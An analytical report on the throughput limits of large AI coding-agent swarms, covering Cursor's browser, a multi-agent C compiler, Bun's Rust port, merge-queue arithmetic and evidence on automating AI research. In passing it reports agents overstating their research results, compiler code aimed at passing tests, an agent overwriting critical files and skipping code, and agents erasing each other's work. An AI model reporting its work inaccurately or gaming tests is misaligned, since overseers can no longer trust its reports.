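In the version that worked, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can give part of the goal to a subplanner, which can divide its part again. Each worker takes one task, works in its own copy of the repository and reports back to the planner that assigned it. Workers never communicate with each other, so they avoid interfering with each other's work only if the planners assign tasks that barely overlap. Willison (2026) reports in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview with the engineer behind the project, that most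 commits had no merge conflicts.

For a time Cursor also had an integrator, one agent that all the workers' code had to pass through. It soon became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers. At the 1,000 commits an hour the swarm eventually reached, it would have had 3.6 seconds per commit. Cursor removed it, and workers pushed to the shared branch and resolved conflicts themselves.

### What 1,000 commits an hour amounted to

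The swarm peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour during a run that lasted a week without human intervention. Lin writes that most runs peaked at several hundred agents and that each run had its own large machine. In the interview with Willison, the figures are about 2,000 agents at the peak, about 300 on each machine, and "thousands of commits per hour". Depending on which figures are right, each agent averaged between half a commit and several commits an hour.

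The peak commit rate is a poor guide to the average. The project had nearly 30,000 commits by late January, and even if all of them were made in that one week, the average would be under 180 an hour.

Commits are also much smaller than tasks. The interview included a live view of one group of agents, which had finished 232 tasks in almost 46 hours and had 111 in progress. Its 120 planners and workers therefore finished about five tasks an hour. At the same rate per agent, 2,000 agents would finish about 84 an hour. One change in a merge queue is closer to a task than to a commit, so the swarm's real output may have been nearer to the example repository's 50 changes an hour than the headline figure suggests.

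Cursor says the work took trillions of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) cites an estimate of 10 to 20 trillion, or several million dollars at list prices. At three million dollars, each commit would have cost about $100.

### Accepting a steady error rate

When Cursor required every commit to be entirely correct, the swarm nearly stopped because one typo or changed interface would halt everyone. Workers left their own tasks to fix the error, and many of them tried to fix it at once and overwrote each other's work.

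Cursor therefore allowed small errors and relied on other agents to fix them soon after. According to Lin, the error rate stayed small and constant, though the code was perhaps rarely error-free. Lin proposes a separate green branch for releases, where an agent regularly takes a snapshot of the code and makes a quick pass to repair it.

The shared branch can be broken almost all the time even if the number of errors holds steady. Suppose 1% of 1,000 commits an hour introduce an error and each error takes six minutes to repair. By Little's law, the branch contains one error on average, and if errors arrive at random, it is error-free about 37% of the time. If 5% of commits introduce an error, the branch contains five on average and is error-free less than 1% of the time.

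An outside check suggests that the browser was closer to the second case. Two days after Cursor's announcement, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the code failed to compile, with 34 errors, and that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. At the peak rate, 100 commits cover only six minutes, so this test alone couldn't show that the browser never worked. But the project's automated checks were also failing, and pull requests had been merged anyway. Cursor soon added build instructions. Willison followed them, and the browser built and opened a window.

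Google also lets some bad changes merge, but at most about 1% of them, and it automatically undoes many of the worst. Cursor's swarm left bad commits in place and repaired the code on top of them. This approach works best for errors that a compiler reports immediately, such as a misspelled name or a call to a function that has changed, and Lin's examples are all of this kind. A feature that compiles but does the wrong thing could stay in the code unnoticed, and Cursor published no rate for such faults.

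### When compiling becomes the limit

With no queue and no integrator, the next limit was the disk. Rust compiles code one package, or crate, at a time, so a small edit to a program that is mostly one crate can mean recompiling a large part of it. Each agent had its own copy of the browser, so hundreds of agents were reading and writing nearly identical build files at many gigabytes a second. For example, if 300 agents each ran a build every five minutes and each build wrote 3 GB, the disk would have to write 3 GB a second continuously.

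Agents were waiting for the compiler instead of writing code, so adding agents lowered *r*, the rate at which each agent submits changes. For a later run, Cursor had the swarm split the browser into many self-contained crates. Agents then spent far less time compiling, and throughput rose several times over. The restructuring left the code badly broken, and the swarm took a few days to get it working again.

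How many agents fit on one machine depends on what they run. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents, and more than half of the runs of that size had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk or processor time. In the final run, each of the 1,000 agents had its own small virtual machine and claimed tasks through a shared database.

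### When every agent meets the same bug

Sixteen agents at Anthropic wrote a C compiler over two weeks for just under $20,000. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini used locks, as Cursor had, but here they worked. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to the shared Git repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. Cursor's lock covered the whole task list, but each of Carlini's covered one task, so agents on different tasks didn't have to wait for each other.

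Running 16 agents in parallel worked well while the compiler they were developing failed many separate tests, because each agent could pick a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is a single large job. They all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one.

The number of distinct visible problems limits how many agents can be useful. If 16 agents each picked one of 100 failing tests at random, they would cover about 15 different tests. With ten failing tests they would cover about eight, and with one they would all do the same work.

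Carlini solved this with GCC, a compiler that already builds the kernel. The test setup compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its share correctly. If it failed, the agent could recompile some of the new compiler's files with GCC to narrow down the fault. This let agents fix different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files still failed together though each worked without the other, and finding these pairs required a further search.

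Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added CI with stricter rules to stop new commits from breaking working code. Tolerating errors does little harm when not much works yet, and more as the program improves.

Claiming tasks also prevents duplicates, which were a common reason for rejecting agents' pull requests in the GitHub data. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) gave agents a shared log to claim and divide work. The share of work that repeated a teammate's fell from 78% to zero, and useful output more than tripled. If total output had stayed the same, removing the duplicates would have multiplied useful output by about 4.5, so the log's overhead probably reduced the gain.

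### Fewer commits, better results

In July 2026 Cursor compared its old swarm with a redesigned one on a new task, rebuilding the SQLite database in Rust from only its 835-page manual. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that after four hours, every configuration of the new swarm passed between 73% and 85% of a hidden test suite, compared with 11% to 77% for the old one. All the new configurations later reached 100%. The gap between the old and new swarms was largest with the model Grok 4.5.

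| Grok 4.5 runs | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 before Cursor paused the run | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Crates | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |

Most of the old swarm's commits probably undid or collided with other agents' work. For this project Cursor had replaced Git with its own version-control system, which peaks at about 1,000 commits a second. The successful Grok run needed only about 500 an hour. If it kept that pace for four hours, it made about 2,000 commits, with up to one conflict for every two commits. The new swarm's improvement may therefore have come more from making fewer commits than from making each one safer.

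Several of the redesign's rules deal with collisions. A neutral agent resolves merge conflicts, because workers tended to overwrite the other side's edit or abandon their own. When a worker flags an overgrown file, the system blocks new commits to it until another agent splits it. Agents record design decisions in shared documents so that planners who disagree don't keep reversing each other's edits to the same files. To stop planners from building the same thing twice, Cursor changed their prompts to require them to ensure that no two parts of the project decide the same question.

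Another rule lets agents break the build on purpose. An agent may change core code outside its own task if it leaves a comment explaining why. Everything that depended on the old version then stops compiling, and each agent that hits the error reads the comment and updates its own part, so the agents don't have to coordinate separately. In a shared product, the broken build would also stop work for every team that uses that code.

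The runs were similar in quality but cost from $1,339 to $10,565, depending on the models. The cheapest run used a strong model for planning and a cheaper one for the workers.

Parallel agents aren't always worth their cost. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had OpenAI's agents build whole programs, alone or with up to 20 helpers. On randomly chosen tasks, helpers raised the share of hidden tests passed by one to five percentage points and multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8. At equal cost, a single agent did at least as well.

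Adding helpers raised scores more on hard tasks, but some of that gain came from extra checking. On one task, an agent working alone stopped after passing 47% of the tests, while the same model with helpers reached 77%. When the researchers added a short instruction to study the original program's behaviour before writing anything, the lone agent reached 75%. A newer model passed 88% alone, and helpers added two points. These tasks are far smaller than a browser, so the result doesn't rule out larger gains for swarms on larger projects.

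### What outsiders found in the code

Software Improvement Group gave the browser 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which puts it among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees, and 2.1 for architecture. It estimates that a typical edit would take about four times as long as in a codebase that scores 4. The firm sells code analysis. Its benchmark also reflects code that people maintain, so agents might cope better with messy code than the score implies.

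The low architecture score matters more for capacity because it means the parts of the program depend heavily on each other. Such code has fewer independent areas, so more pending changes can conflict, and a swarm that writes it quickly makes it harder for later agents to work in parallel. Cursor later split the code into separate crates, which should help, but it published no scores comparing versions from before and after the split.

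The C compiler fared better. In his review, *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who built the Clang compiler, calls it a competent textbook implementation. But several of its design choices seemed aimed at passing the tests, and Lattner doubted that it would work well beyond them. Carlini himself reports that it passed 99% of most compiler test suites, but that the programs it produced were slower than those GCC produces with optimisation switched off.

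### What carries over to a product with users

| Project | Agents at once | What agents could check their work against | Cost | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | up to about 2,000 | Web standards, reference images | several million dollars, by an outside estimate | None |
| C compiler | 16 | Compiler test suites, GCC | about $20,000 | None |
| SQLite in Rust | not stated | SQLite's manual | $1,339 to $10,565 | None |
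| Fermat's Last Theorem | 1,000 | Lean's proof checker | not stated | None |
| Bun | 64 | The product's existing tests | about $165,000 | 22 million downloads a month |

The first four projects had no users to harm and no human reviewers to wait for, and their goals were unusually clear. Web standards already divide a browser into parts that planners can hand out, and a proof checker can determine whether each step is correct. Even so, Cursor's agents went deep into rarely used features because their instructions were vague, and the design of its first simple browser could not be extended into a full one. Most product work has a much less complete specification.

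The lessons about organisation should carry over, since they don't depend on tolerating errors. A team can give agents tasks that barely overlap, let them claim each task separately, avoid making all the others wait for one slow agent, and keep packages small enough to compile quickly.

A steady error rate is harder to transfer. In the example repository, faulty changes and real conflicts total 140 to 175 a day, or six to seven an hour. If all of them merged and agents took an hour to find and fix each one, six or seven would be live at any time, and the repository would almost never be green. Each of the twelve areas would be clean only 54% to 62% of the time. Each release would start with about half a dozen repairs, which is manageable once a day but not every hour, which is how often Honeycomb releases.

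### Bun's port to Rust

Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, is the best example of a swarm changing an existing product. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used 64 agents in May 2026 to translate its roughly 535,000 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and made the agents, so this is a company's account of its own product.

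The agents had to share files because the disk could not hold a separate copy of the repository for each one. About two minutes into the full run, they were hiding and erasing each other's uncommitted work with Git commands. Sumner banned every Git command except committing a specific file, and also banned running the compiler because it was slow. The work was still too slow, so Sumner split the agents into four groups of 16, each with its own copy of the repository.

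The agents translated all 1,448 files before any of the code worked. The workflow then ran the compiler on each of about 100 crates and saved the roughly 16,000 errors to a file. The agents divided the errors by crate, so they had thousands of distinct problems to work on, and many agents could use the results of one compiler run. Two other agents reviewed each piece of work and saw only the edits, not the author's reasoning.

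The port took 6,502 commits, which cost about $25 each and peaked at 695 an hour. The CI system tested 135 builds, or one for every 48 commits, while Uber's merge queue needs about two runs for each change. But the port's failing commits stayed on a side branch. Sumner merged the port only after the full test suite, with more than a million checks, passed on all six platforms with no tests skipped or deleted. It reached the main branch as one change of about a million lines.

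By July the team had found 19 bugs introduced by the port and fixed them all. In one, a step that updated the development server sat inside a check that Rust removes from release builds, so the update worked in testing but failed for users. Anthropic has used the Rust version in Claude Code since June, which Willison (2026) confirmed by finding Rust source file names inside the program.

Kelley (2026), who created Bun's previous language, Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the old code should be enough for a million lines that nobody had reviewed. Sumner did read much of the code alongside the original, but one person can't read a million lines closely in 11 days. The 19 known faults partly support Kelley, since the tests missed all of them. But 19 is few for a change of that size, though others may still be undiscovered.

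Gergely suggests in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that other teams could repeat the port if they have a very strong test suite, an engineer who knows the code well, and the money for tokens. A translation also has an advantage over new features, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Another Cursor project had the same advantage when it moved the company's own editor from one interface library to another in just over three weeks. That change added 266,000 lines, removed 193,000, and passed CI, but still needed careful review.

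A side branch where commits may fail suits large migrations of this kind better than everyday work. The longer it stays open, the more changes it has to absorb from the main branch. In the example repository, up to 13,200 other changes would merge during an 11-day port, so the team would have to stop other work on that code or choose an area that no other agents were editing.

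## Finding the binding limit: a worked estimate

Comparing the stages requires more invented numbers for the example repository: 20 reviewers, who each review for three hours a day, and 500 test machines. The rest is unchanged: 100 agents, 50 changes an hour, 30-minute test runs and twelve independent areas. The table shows each stage at full use, so planning should be based on about 80% of these figures.

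| Stage | Changes an hour | Agents served | Assumption that matters most | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review, people read everything | 10 | 20 | 15 minutes a review | Let a program approve low-risk changes |
| Review, people read a fifth | 50 | 100 | The share a program can safely approve | Extend approval one kind of change at a time |
| Queue, one change at a time | 2 | 4 | Length of a test run | Test several changes at once |
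| Queue, batches of 20 | 14 | 28 | Finding the faulty change costs nothing | Rerun only the failed tests, or use a chain |
| Queue, one optimistic chain | 40 | 80 | 5% of changes fail and none conflict | Test changes alone before they enter |
| The same chain, 9.5% of runs failing at random | 14 | 28 | How often tests flake | Rerun and quarantine |
| A chain for each area, with real conflicts | 64–73 | 130–145 | Share of changes touching shared code | Move shared code into separate parts |
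| Tests before merging, 500 machines | 71 | 143 | Tests run for each change | Fewer tests or more machines |

Tests after merging have no row because one run covers however many changes have merged.

The chains for separate areas can support fewer agents than the 270 to 310 estimated earlier, because that estimate left out changes to shared code. The machine count assumed that one change in ten touches a library every area uses, and such a change has to pass in all twelve chains. Of the 50 changes an hour, 45 are spread across the areas and 5 enter every chain, so each chain receives 8.75 an hour instead of about 4. At Uber's conflict rates, a chain can settle 11 to 13 changes an hour, which allows 64 to 73 an hour for the whole repository. Adding areas can't raise the limit past 220 to 255 agents, because every chain would still receive all the shared changes.

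### How the limit moves

Suppose the team starts with a one-at-a-time queue and people reviewing every change. The queue limits the team to four agents. Switching to a single optimistic chain raises the queue's limit to about 23, allowing for faults, conflicts, random failures and resubmissions, so review becomes the binding limit at 20. If a program handles 80% of approvals, review can support 100 agents, but the repository gains only three because the chain's limit is still 23. Rerunning failed tests raises that limit to about 50. Using separate chains raises the queue's limit to 130–145, and review becomes the binding limit again, at 100.

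With the 80% allowance, the queue can serve 102 to 117 agents and the machines can serve 114. The 20 reviewers can serve only 80, so the team needs five more reviewers.

### A check against BMW's queue

*Improving Merge Pipeline Throughput in Continuous Integration via Pull Request Prioritization* (Jungwirth, Gruber and Fraser, 2025) describes a real queue of about this size. BMW's repository for driving software has about 80 million lines of code, and a test run averages 60 minutes. If the queue tested one change at a time, it would merge 24 a day, but roughly 400 arrive. BMW therefore runs three optimistic chains, each testing between 7 and 25 changes at once.

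Over 15 business days, 506 changes failed in BMW's queue and 7,221 passed, a failure rate of 6.5%. Every change had already passed its tests alone, so this rate is the nearest published match to the example's estimate that 6.5–9.5% of changes conflict with another pending one. Some of the failures may have been random.

At 6.5%, a chain that tests 25 changes at a time settles about 12 per run, so three equally busy chains settle at most 37 an hour. BMW's changes, about 515 a business day, average only 21 an hour over 24 hours. But if 60% of them arrived during the eight business hours, that would be 39 an hour, and a backlog would build until evening. The average change waits 50 minutes before its tests start, so the formula seems to give about the right capacity.

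In the BMW study, the researchers dropped 16 of 105 days from their training data because of major infrastructure problems. The test-automation company mabl (2026) has lost a day at a time to a broken merge queue. If the example's queue ran at 80% of capacity and stopped for one day while the agents kept submitting, 1,200 changes would pile up. With spare capacity of 12.5 changes an hour, the queue would take four days to clear them.

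### From 10 agents to 10,000

The next table shows what each fleet size needs, including the 80% allowance. It assumes that people read a fifth of the changes and that the test suite stays the same size. The areas column assumes equal traffic and no changes to shared code. The incident estimates use Honeycomb's rate of roughly one per 50 merges.

| Agents | Changes an hour | Reviewers | Areas, with a chain in each | Test machines | Incidents a day |
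|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 44 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 25 | 5–6 | 440 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 49–56 | 4,400 | 240 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 490–560 | 44,000 | 2,400 |

**At 10 agents**, a one-at-a-time queue is the binding limit, and a single chain removes it. People can still read every pull request. Even so, seven of the example's agents would submit about 2,500 pull requests a month, which is what more than 500 engineers merge into GitHub's own monorepo, according to tianpan.co (2026), a personal blog.

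At 100 agents, review is the binding limit. A program would have to approve 80% of changes, well above the 58% at Vercel or the 30–40% that ZenML's *Building a Self-Improving AI Coding Agent Factory* reports for Cursor.

**At 1,000 agents**, review is still the tightest limit, because 20 reviewers could read only 2% of the changes. If the team accepted that level of review, the queue would become the limit, since 500 changes would arrive each hour and twelve areas can handle only 64–73. About 50 equal areas would be enough only if well under 2% of changes touched shared code, because every chain has to process every shared change.

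The alternative is a queue that predicts which changes will fail. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues replayed changes at rates up to 500 an hour, this fleet's rate, and at that rate Uber's queue performed almost as well as one with perfect predictions. But this was a simulation using one company's changes, so it isn't a sound basis for planning capacity.

**At 10,000 agents**, the queue is the limit, because 5,000 changes an hour is ten times the highest rate in that replay. The team would have to merge first and test the merged code in batches, as Google does, or stop keeping everything in one repository. Code storage could also become a limit. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring* that the lab passed 30,000 merges a day by September and had to replace Git across its whole codebase. That is 1,250 merges an hour, the rate that 2,500 agents would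 produce in this example.

Ten thousand agents would submit four times as much. Over a year, that would equal about 3.4% of the 1.3 billion pull requests that EconoTimes says were merged on GitHub in the year to September. GitHub expects its new architecture to raise total throughput 35-fold, according to Hüber, so storage may not be the binding limit for long. The limit set by incidents is harder to remove. Keeping incidents at 24 a day would require a rate of one per 5,000 merges, a hundredth of Honeycomb's.

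### Which assumption moves the answer most

The table halves and doubles one assumption at a time for the 20 reviewers and twelve areas. It uses full capacities and assumes that the team buys whatever machines it needs.

| Change to the assumptions | Agents review can serve | Agents the queue can serve | Agents the repository can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 130–145 | 100 |
| 15-minute test runs | 100 | 255–295 | 100 |
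| 60-minute test runs | 100 | 64–73 | 64–73 |
| People read 10% of changes | 200 | 130–145 | 130–145 |
| People read 40% of changes | 50 | 130–145 | 50 |
| 24 areas | 100 | 160–185 | 100 |
| 6 areas | 100 | 89–103 | 89–100 |

The estimate depends most on the share of changes that people read, rising from 50 agents to about 140 as that share falls. Longer test runs can cut the estimate by a third, but shorter ones don't raise it while review is the limit. The number of areas hardly matters in this range, but a repository that is all one area can absorb only 22 to 26 agents, about as few as one where people read every change.

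The order changes once people read less than about 15% of changes, because the queue then becomes the binding limit. From that point, halving the run time doubles the number of agents the codebase can absorb. Doubling the number of areas from 12 to 24 adds only 27%, while halving the share of changes that touch shared code from 10% to 5% adds about 35%. A team at that stage would do better to break up its shared libraries than to divide its products more finely.

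### Signs that a limit has been reached

A team can watch for these limits in records it already keeps. Normal levels differ between companies, so the published figures are for comparison.

| Sign | What to count | Published figure | What it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue age | Wait before a change's tests start | 50 minutes on average at BMW, 45 hours at the front of OpenStack's stalled queue | Merge queue |
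| Aborted builds | Runs cancelled, and runs per change | 40–65% cancelled at Uber, with up to six runs per change | Too many failures ahead in the queue |
| Reruns | Failures that disappear on unchanged code | 9% of commits at GitHub before it managed flaky tests, 0.5% after | Flaky tests |
| Unreviewed changes | Approvals within minutes and without a comment | 18% in under five minutes at Vercel | Review |
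| Incidents | Incidents per merge | From 0.7 to 1.2 times the 2024 level in one quarter at Honeycomb | Faults that no earlier stage caught |

Queue age is the easiest sign to see, but the other signs are needed to explain it. More random failures cause more aborted builds, which make the queue older. If the queue ages while reruns and aborted builds stay level, the fleet is submitting too much. GitHub described a similar chain reaction in its own service in April, when traffic deepened the queues and retries added more traffic.

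Overloaded reviewers may leave no queue, because people who have too much to read can approve changes faster by reading them less carefully. The waiting time then looks healthy while the reviews get worse. A rise in approvals without comments is an earlier sign of this than incidents are.

### Splitting, slowing or enlarging

When a limit binds, a team can split the repository, slow the agents down, or have each agent put more work into one change.

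**Splitting** raises the capacity of the queue and reduces the tests each change needs, but reviewers still have just as much to read. BMW's three chains each cover one part of its driving software. Jungwirth and colleagues warn that a fixed split can miss breakages between projects and overload one chain while others are quiet. BMW joins the three into one chain every night so that interdependent changes across projects can merge. Separate repositories make this problem harder, because an edit that spans two of them becomes two changes that have to merge in the right order.

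**Slowing the agents** adds no capacity, but the loss can be smaller than it seems. Suppose the queue can process 40 changes an hour and the fleet submits 50. The backlog grows by 240 a day, and each waiting change has more time to conflict with others. If agents could start a task only when the number of open changes was below a fixed limit, submissions would fall to 40 an hour and the queue would merge at least as much as before. The fleet would lose a fifth of its working time, but agents could use some of that time to update their copies and retest before they submit.

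The limit has to be built into the system that hands out tasks. Before Effect received the 207 pull requests, its maintainer Tim Smart had asked Kit Langton not to send a hundred a day, but according to Arnaldi, Langton gave the agent a target of 99.

**Enlarging each change** would barely raise the throughput of an optimistic chain. Each stage's limit is measured in changes, so combining four two-hour tasks into one change would cut an agent's load, *r*, from 0.5 to 0.125. But the combined change would be sound only 81% of the time (0.95⁴), so the chain would settle 5.4 changes per run instead of 20. That is 43 tasks an hour, up from 40, and a single fault would send back four tasks' work.

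Larger changes help more in a one-at-a-time queue, where they raise the rate from 1.9 tasks an hour to about 6.5. Each one acts as a batch that the queue can't split. Larger changes also need up to three quarters fewer test runs if the four tasks in a change are all in the same area.

Reviewers gain little from larger changes, since they still have the same code to read. Larger changes can also delay everyone else. Juloori and colleagues trained models to predict how long a run takes, and the most influential signal was the number of build targets a change touched. Enlarging changes works best for a mechanical edit repeated across one area, where people can review the program that made the edit, as Meta does.

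## What would limit automated software research and development

The estimate for the example repository covers work only up to the merge. A team that merges everything its agents write still has to choose what to build, try it on users or hardware, and judge whether it worked. Faster merging doesn't shorten these steps, and they take up a larger share of research and development (R&D) than of routine maintenance.

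### Amdahl's formula

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued that the part of a program that has to run in sequence limits the gain from adding processors. The formula named after him applies to any job that speeds up only in part. Suppose a share *s* of a project's time goes to work that becomes *k* times faster, while the rest stays as slow as before. The project then takes (1 − s) + s/k of its old time, so the speed-up is

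1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

| Share of time spent on code (*s*) | Code twice as fast | 10 times | 100 times | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

If writing and merging code takes half of a project's time, agents that do both instantly would only double the project's speed. Agents ten times as fast as people would get most of that gain.

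A hypothetical project might take 100 hours: 10 to choose the idea, 50 to write and merge code, 30 to run experiments and 10 to judge the results. Agents that write and merge code ten times as fast would cut the total to 55 hours. Making them ten times faster again would save another 4.5 hours, while halving experiment time would save 15.

Amdahl's law assumes that the work stays the same, but teams tend to change what they do when part of it gets faster. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made this point in the newsletter Import AI, in reply to a reader who had raised the law. Clark expects people to improve the quality of whatever AI can't yet fully do. A team that spends its saved hours on more careful experiments may finish no sooner but get better results, and the formula would show no gain. Clark also argues that firms would become faster and need less labour even if AI improved at engineering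 but not at research.

### Waiting for users and hardware

Amdahl's formula gives the time one project takes, not the number a team can finish in a year. A hundred projects can wait for results at the same time, so by Little's law a longer wait means more open projects, not fewer finished ones. The wait limits how many projects a team can finish when each one builds on the last one's result. If a test on users takes two weeks, a team can run at most 26 such tests in sequence each year, however many agents it has.

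The number of available users limits how many product changes a team can test on them. Product teams often run A/B tests, in which they give a new feature to a random group of users and compare them with another group. A common rule of thumb is that the number of people needed in each group is 16 times the variance of the outcome, divided by the square of the difference the team wants to detect. If 5% of visitors buy something and the team wants to detect a rise to 5.1%, the variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and the difference is 0.001, so each group needs 760,000 people.

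A product with ten million users could run six such tests at once if nobody took part in more than one. At two weeks per test, it could run 156 a year, about the number of changes the example fleet submits in three hours. Most changes don't need a test like this, and a user can take part in several tests if the features don't affect each other. But detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people, so a fleet that produces many small improvements would soon be unable to measure most of them.

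The supply of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI models, similarly limits research on those models. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 GPUs and a typical experiment occupies 64 of them for two days, or 3,072 GPU-hours. The laboratory can run about eight experiments a day. If its agents propose 80 a day, the other 72 wait or never run. More agents would only lengthen the queue, unless they were better at choosing which experiments to run. Doubling each experiment's chance of success would produce as many successes, on average, as adding another 1,000 GPUs.

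### A job that is nearly all code

Some large jobs involve almost no waiting of this kind. Thousands of Google's production models use TensorFlow, an older machine learning framework, and the company is moving to a newer one, JAX. *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* (Rogers and Ranganathan, 2026) estimates that this type of migration takes large organisations hundreds or even thousands of engineer-years.

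Google's first attempts used one general-purpose agent, which overwrote critical files and skipped parts of the code. The later system splits the job among a planner, an orchestrator and a coder. The planner uses a compiler's analysis to map dependencies between parts of the code, and schedules the parts with no unmigrated dependencies first. The orchestrator groups the steps into manageable pieces, supplies instructions and examples from earlier manual migrations, and recovers when a step doesn't build. The coder writes each piece, then tests and fixes it until it works.

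The system can also check its own results unusually well. For each layer, one of the blocks that make up a model, it searches for the input on which the old and new versions disagree most. If both versions give nearly the same output even on that input, the translation is very probably right. A language model then scores the code against an architectural checklist. On complex YouTube models, the agents were 6.4 to 8 times as fast as a manual migration, which cut several engineer-months of work to a few weeks, followed by expert review.

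Faster writing does not speed up review. If a migration used to take 24 weeks of writing and four of review, making the writing seven times as fast would shorten the whole job from 28 weeks to about seven and a half, a speedup of 3.8 times. A new model design also has no old version to compare it with, so agents would lack their strongest check.

### What the laboratories report

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating parts of the work with humans still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. An internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed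 to more computing power and organisational investment.

People steer 88% of changes, which helps explain why progress didn't speed up. If the other 12% took no human time and nothing else changed, the human work on code would shrink by 12%, making coding 1.14 times as fast. The true speed-up for coding should be higher, because the changes that people steer are presumably faster than before too, but coding is only one stage of research and development.

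In November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more bullish. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI helps researchers design model architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the self-improvement process runs on its own.

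Both accounts can be true. If steady progress needs more and more effort, AI could supply much of the extra effort while the rate of progress stayed the same. Releases can also speed up without research speeding up. Where the accounts conflict, a measured index deserves more weight than an interview about a run of successful launches.

OpenAI and Anthropic make more ambitious claims. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race* repeats OpenAI's statement that its model GPT-5.6 Sol "autonomously post-trained" another, GPT-5.6 Luna. Post-training shapes how a model behaves, after a long first phase in which it learns to predict text. Anthropic says Claude already helps to build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Clark (2026)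 wrote in *Automating AI Research* in May that the vast majority of the people he meets at frontier laboratories and around Silicon Valley code entirely through AI, and increasingly have it write the tests and check the code too.

These statements show how much of the work now involves AI, but they aren't enough to calculate a speed-up. Merge counts are slightly better evidence. At the AI laboratory that Rojas described, daily merges rose twelvefold. If all of its coding had become twelve times faster, its research would run 1.8 times as fast where code was half the work, 3.8 times where it was 80%, and 7.7 times where it was 95%. These figures may be too high, because agents may have split the same work into smaller changes.

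### Tests of single stages

Independent groups have tested parts of the R&D process separately, mostly on coding tasks with checkable answers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on newer and harder tasks, and found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold rise each year.

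A program can check the answers to METR's tasks. When a person has to check them, the productivity gain depends on how long checking takes. Suppose an agent correctly completes half of the tasks that would take an expert 27 hours, and the expert needs three hours to check each answer. The expert then spends an average of six hours checking for each correct result, and gets 4.5 times as much done as by working alone. If the tasks and the checking both take ten times as long, the gain is still 4.5 times.

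METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot closer to research. METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 reached the others' eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8. Because the pilot compared two models, it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. It also counted only hours of active work, so the 1.8 leaves out time spent waiting for the script to run, which matters for Amdahl's formula.

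Agents did much worse when they had to come up with the idea themselves. The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could discover a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The technique came from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

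The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. It uses only one human technique, which people published because it worked, and leaves out the human attempts that failed. Still, the agents had a clear goal, a budget and a score to improve, which is more guidance than most research projects offer.

The result is also relevant to judging, because the agents' write-ups overstated what they had achieved. A laboratory that accepted such reports unchecked would base its next experiments on gains that didn't exist. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a similar weakness. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most benchmarks miss this because they contain only narrow tasks whose success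 is easy to verify.

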